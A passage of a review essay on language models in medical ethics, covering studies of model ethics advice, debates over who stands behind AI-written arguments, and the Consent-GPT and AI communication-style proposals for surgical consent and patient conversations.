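One audit, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, looked at how far the models agree with each other. The researchers wrote 60 new dilemmas and put each one to five models three times. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model had to answer yes or no, give a reason and state its confidence. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero. This comparison can show whether the advice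 a doctor gets would depend on which company's product the hospital had bought, but not which model is right.

Another approach is to ask readers which advice they find more useful. The pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* used twenty dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the *New York Times*. People with experience of ethical decision-making compared Appiah's advice with GPT-4's. The researchers had shown GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that participants would not choose on style alone. As the study's title indicates, readers' trust depended on the quality of the advice and on what they knew about its source.

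### Whether someone has to stand behind the argument

The disagreement about AI and ethics is about whether good ethics depends only on the text, or also on someone having reasoned their way to it and being prepared to defend it. Tests like these are the right kind of evidence if only the text matters, and models already do well on some of them, but even a perfect score would not be enough if a person's reasoning matters too.

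The philosopher Gary Ostertag took a strong version of the second view in another commentary on AUTOGEN. He argued that a language model's text lacks meaning in the ordinary sense because nobody intends to communicate anything by it. An automatic email reply does have meaning, because we can trace it to a person who wanted to tell senders that their message had arrived. Ostertag worried that readers, who have to take a good deal on trust, would assume a model's text had the same kind of backing.

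The AUTOGEN authors reply that words can have meaning apart from anyone's intention. Courts interpret a treaty by the ordinary meaning of its terms and by what states have done since, as well as by what its drafters intended. Models also learn from text written by people who meant something by it. The authors' main answer is that a human should check and edit everything a model writes. Someone who reviews a passage and affirms it takes responsibility for it and gives it their own intention, even if they change nothing.

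Having a person endorse a model's writing works well when the person has thought about the passage. The authors had one of their models write the reply's last sentence, which recommends co-creation between humans and AI over restrictions, and they endorsed it. They had defended that position for several pages, so their endorsement had plenty of reasoning behind it. But someone can approve a paragraph in a few seconds even if finding its flaw would take an afternoon. A busy author could approve an argument they only roughly followed, and readers would then have someone to blame for it even though no one had thought it through.

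AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had left open, and a computer can check those proofs. But the only way to check an ethical argument is to do more ethical analysis, so vetting a model's arguments carefully takes much of the skill and effort that the model was supposed to save.

The lack of a reasoner behind a model's text matters less when readers can check the argument themselves. Readers of a journal article have the whole argument and time to study it, and a good objection to assisted dying is just as good if a machine wrote it. They still have to trust that the author has described the cases fairly and left out nothing important. A doctor who asks for advice about a frightened patient refusing surgery may have only a few minutes, and may not notice that the advice mistakenly equates fear with incapacity. It then matters a great deal whether someone who knows the difference has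 thought about that patient.

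## How the editorial was cited, and what its authors wrote next about medicine

Hagendorff (2024), in *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, cites the January 2023 editorial on the risk that language models will flood the scientific literature with poor manuscripts. A bad paper that once took weeks to write might now take an afternoon, but reviewers still need as long to recognize that it is bad. A flood would therefore waste reviewers' time even if journals rejected every paper.

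Hagendorff's article is a scoping review, which maps what a field discusses without judging who is right. Hagendorff screened 1,120 papers, analyzed 179 of them paragraph by paragraph, and listed 378 ethical issues in 19 topic areas. Fairness was mentioned most often. Copyright and authorship ranked 17th, and writing and research, where Hagendorff cites the editorial, ranked 18th, ahead only of a miscellaneous group. The main questions in medical ethics journals in 2023 were a small part of the wider debate, though probably not quite as small as the ranking suggests, because Hagendorff's search terms included AI safety and alignment but nothing on authorship or publishing.

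Hagendorff complains that much of the literature repeats earlier publications without checking them, so a worry can look well established just because many papers repeat it. One of Hagendorff's examples is the common claim that language models leak personal information, although there is evidence that they are bad at connecting such information with a particular person. Hagendorff does not dispute the warning about a flood of manuscripts, but the complaint applies to it too. The January editorial appeared too early to include figures on such a flood, so anyone who cites it as evidence of one is citing a forecast. Evidence would have to come from the journals, whose editors know how many papers they receive and how many they reject as poor.

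McMillan and Zohny have also referred back to their editorial. Zohny cited it for the more hopeful idea of using a language model as a devil's advocate.

### The second editorial

The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published *Generative AI and medical ethics*, the second editorial by Zohny and colleagues, on 23 January 2024, the day after Hagendorff stopped looking for new papers. Like the first, it is two pages long. The two new co-authors were Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp, both from the AUTOGEN team.

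They observed that much of the debate had moved on from whether people may use language models at all in a broad setting, such as work or school, and that scholars were increasingly asking what criteria should govern particular uses. A medical school, for instance, might ask whether a student may have ChatGPT correct the grammar of an essay when the examiners mark only the argument, which is much easier to answer than whether students may use ChatGPT at all.

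The four authors also expected language models to become a pervasive part of many people's lives, and thought a general ban was neither possible nor desirable. Either reason would be enough to reject a general ban, but neither counts against a narrow one. A hospital can keep chatbots out of its consent conversations even if many of its patients use them at home, so someone still has to make the case for each use.

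The two points that later works attribute to the first editorial, the flood of manuscripts and the devil's advocate, both concern writing and argument. The second editorial has a wider scope. In it, the authors wrote in 2024 of risks to people in general and to "our fellow creatures", which presumably means animals. Hagendorff criticises the literature on generative AI for neglecting animals, so this mention was unusual, though brief. The two editorials need not conflict, since one can worry about bad manuscripts and still oppose a general ban.

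### Handing the consent conversation to a chatbot

The article directly after the 2024 editorial in the same issue examines one of these uses. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2024) ask whether surgeons may delegate part of the consent process to a chatbot. Only Earp worked on both pieces.

Patients usually have two conversations before an operation. They first talk to the surgeon about their options and what matters to them, and decide in principle to go ahead. Later, somebody explains the procedure and its risks, answers questions and asks for a signature. In the NHS and many other health systems, surgeons often leave the second conversation to a junior doctor.

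Allen and colleagues imagine an app doing it instead. Their example is Jane, who has three children and wants a tubal ligation, a permanent form of sterilisation. She could ask the app questions at home in the weeks before surgery. A transcript would go to Jane, her doctor and her medical records, and the doctor would briefly confirm her consent on the day. The app would refer any concerns it could not deal with to the doctor.

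The case for the app depends heavily on how poorly consent is obtained now. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 57% had never had a senior colleague formally explain the procedure to them, and 73.3% had never been supervised while taking consent. Patients often have the conversation on the morning of the operation, when few people would feel free to ask for another week to think. An app could give them that time, and it might also be quicker for the hospital. In a study of an AI consent agent called Gia, patients completed the process 11 days sooner after referral than with human staff.

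Allen and colleagues do not fully endorse the app. But they think it would probably do better than junior doctors wherever delegating to junior doctors is acceptable, and that if evidence confirms this, doctors might even have a duty to use it. However, junior doctors who have had no briefing are a low standard. A hospital could also brief them properly and hold the conversation a week earlier.

Surgeons should worry most that the app may not recognise when it needs a doctor's help. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, requires anyone who takes on this task to feel competent to do it and to agree to refer back when they need help. Allen and colleagues concede that a language model could not assess its own abilities, or be responsible for what it tells patients, as a junior doctor can. They answer that the treating doctor would remain responsible, as now, and that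 the app's developers should share liability for harm from its errors.

In their own demonstration, they asked GPT-4, which had no special medical training, to act as the app, and typed in Jane's side of the conversation. When Jane wrote that she was not sure about the operation but did not want to upset her partner, GPT-4 replied that the decision was hers, suggested a thorough discussion with her partner, and added that she might want to consult her doctor or a counsellor. The reply is kind and mostly sensible. But Jane's remark could mean that her partner is pressing her into the operation, in which case her consent would not be voluntary and a thorough discussion with him might make things worse. A good junior doctor would ask her about it or fetch the surgeon, whereas GPT-4 left it to Jane to tell someone.

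Later Jane complains that nobody warned her about pain, and GPT-4's reply includes an apology "if you feel" that the information was incomplete. She has a point, because the explanation printed in the article lists six possible complications but does not mention pain.

The surgeon could catch both problems by reading the transcript. But early studies suggest that patients spend longer on consent conversations with an AI, so the transcripts may be long. The surgeon might save little time if they read them carefully, and could miss the line about the partner if they skim. Allen and colleagues accept that researchers still need to find out how long this review takes. Even so, a transcript improves on the usual written note, because a surgeon cannot tell from a note what a junior doctor forgot to mention.

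Some courts would not allow the arrangement at all. In *Shinal v Toms*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found that a neurosurgeon had failed to get valid consent because he had left part of the job of informing the patient to an assistant. By that reasoning, a surgeon could not delegate the job to either the app or the junior doctor.

### What the public thinks of consent by chatbot

Allen, Hannikainen and Savulescu (2025), in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, tested whether people would accept consent obtained this way. They gave 376 people in the UK the same transcript, generated by GPT-4, of a consent conversation about gallbladder surgery. They told some participants that the patient had been talking to the surgeon, others to a junior doctor, and the rest to Consent-GPT. In every version the surgeon checked the paperwork before operating.

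Participants generally thought the patient's consent through the app was valid, but they rated it lower than consent through a human. They were also slightly more inclined to support suing the hospital if something went wrong when the app was used. They cared more about whether the patient had been warned about the complication than about who had given the warning.

The words were identical, so worse information cannot explain the lower ratings. If anything, the design favoured the app, which the patient could use at any time over two weeks, while the surgeon and the junior doctor each had ten minutes on the morning of the operation. Ten minutes is realistic. In a survey of 550 UK surgeons cited in *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 49% finished consent discussions in that time or less. However, the participants were judging somebody else's consent, and the oldest was 60, while many surgical patients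 are older.

A poster by Allen reports what appears to be an earlier survey, in which 95.6% of participants thought consent was valid when the surgeon had delegated it to a junior doctor, and 80.6% when the surgeon had delegated it to the app. If one patient in five doubted that they had properly agreed to their operation, a hospital would have a practical problem even if its lawyers considered the consent valid.

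The experiment cannot show whether an app would respond well to a patient like Jane, because the researchers fixed the transcript in advance. They suggest a hybrid in which the AI provides information and the patient still has a meaningful conversation with a person. This would address much of the worry about Jane's partner if the person talking to Jane asked about her reasons as well as confirming her signature, though it would also take up some of the time the app was supposed to save.

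### Letting patients choose how the doctor speaks

Consent-GPT would leave the earlier conversation, about what the patient wants, to the surgeon, but Zohny has since proposed using language models in that conversation too. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that patients want different things from their doctors. Some want a clear recommendation from an expert, while others want to talk through their values at length, and the same person may want one during an emergency and the other a month later. *The doctor will speak as you prefer?* (Zohny, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a post on the journal's blog, adds that patients can hardly predict how their doctor will communicate.

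They were also responding to a fear of "machine paternalism", in which software imposes values the patient never chose. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life. A patient who would give up a few months to avoid a gruelling treatment would get the options in the wrong order.

Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each of Emanuel and Emanuel's four well-known communication styles. They also gave it the case of a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre breast cancer and asked it to write a conversation between her and a doctor.

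| Style | What the doctor does | What GPT-4's doctor did |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Judges what is best for the patient | Recommended a mastectomy, followed by hormone therapy |
| Informative | Gives the facts and leaves the choice to the patient | Explained surgery, radiation, hormone therapy and chemotherapy |
| Interpretive | Helps the patient work out what matters to her | Planned surgery and hormone therapy, avoiding chemotherapy if possible |
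| Deliberative | Discusses which values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade | Proposed a lumpectomy with radiation and hormone therapy |

The conversations fit the four descriptions well. But GPT-4 wrote both the doctor's and the patient's lines, so they are better evidence that it can reproduce the styles than that it could keep to one with a real patient who panics or keeps changing the subject.

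They also point out that a patient who thinks she is choosing only how the doctor talks to her may in effect be choosing an operation. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the whole breast, while the deliberative doctor proposed removing only the tumour and a margin around it. A hospital could fix the medical recommendation in advance and let the model vary only the tone, but this would defeat the purpose of the interpretive and deliberative styles, in which the patient's values are supposed to affect the plan.

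Zohny and colleagues themselves warn that a model may reinforce patients' biases and that its persuasiveness may lead to unintended manipulation. The interpretive conversation comes close to the first risk. The patient says she has heard chemotherapy can be really tough. In the printed extracts, the doctor does not ask what she has heard or tell her how much chemotherapy might improve her chances, and soon sums up her wish to avoid it as one of her preferences. She may well have good reasons for that wish, but a doctor trying to help her understand her own values would first find out whether what she feared was true.

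Manipulation is a greater risk in the deliberative style, because the patient has agreed to let the doctor try to change her mind. Human doctors can also push too hard, and Zohny and colleagues admit that it is hard to agree on how much persuasion is too much. A model could at least keep a record of the conversation for someone else to check, as Consent-GPT would.

More recent evidence favours a smaller version of the proposal, in which a doctor decides what to tell the patient and a model helps with the wording. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (Barone, 2026) found that patients consistently preferred rewritten answers for their clarity and emotional tone, but that no model surpassed physicians on measures of information quality. Patients can judge well whether an answer is clear and kind, but they are usually less able to judge whether it is correct, so their preferences cannot replace a doctor's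 check.

Patients' preferences may also depend on not knowing who wrote a message. Digital Health Insights' *Patients prefer AI-written messages … until they learn “who” wrote them* (2025) describes studies from Stanford and Duke in which people preferred AI-written replies to medical questions but would rather not know that an AI had written them. A patient who picks an AI doctor's style knows it is an AI, so may like its answers less than these studies suggest.
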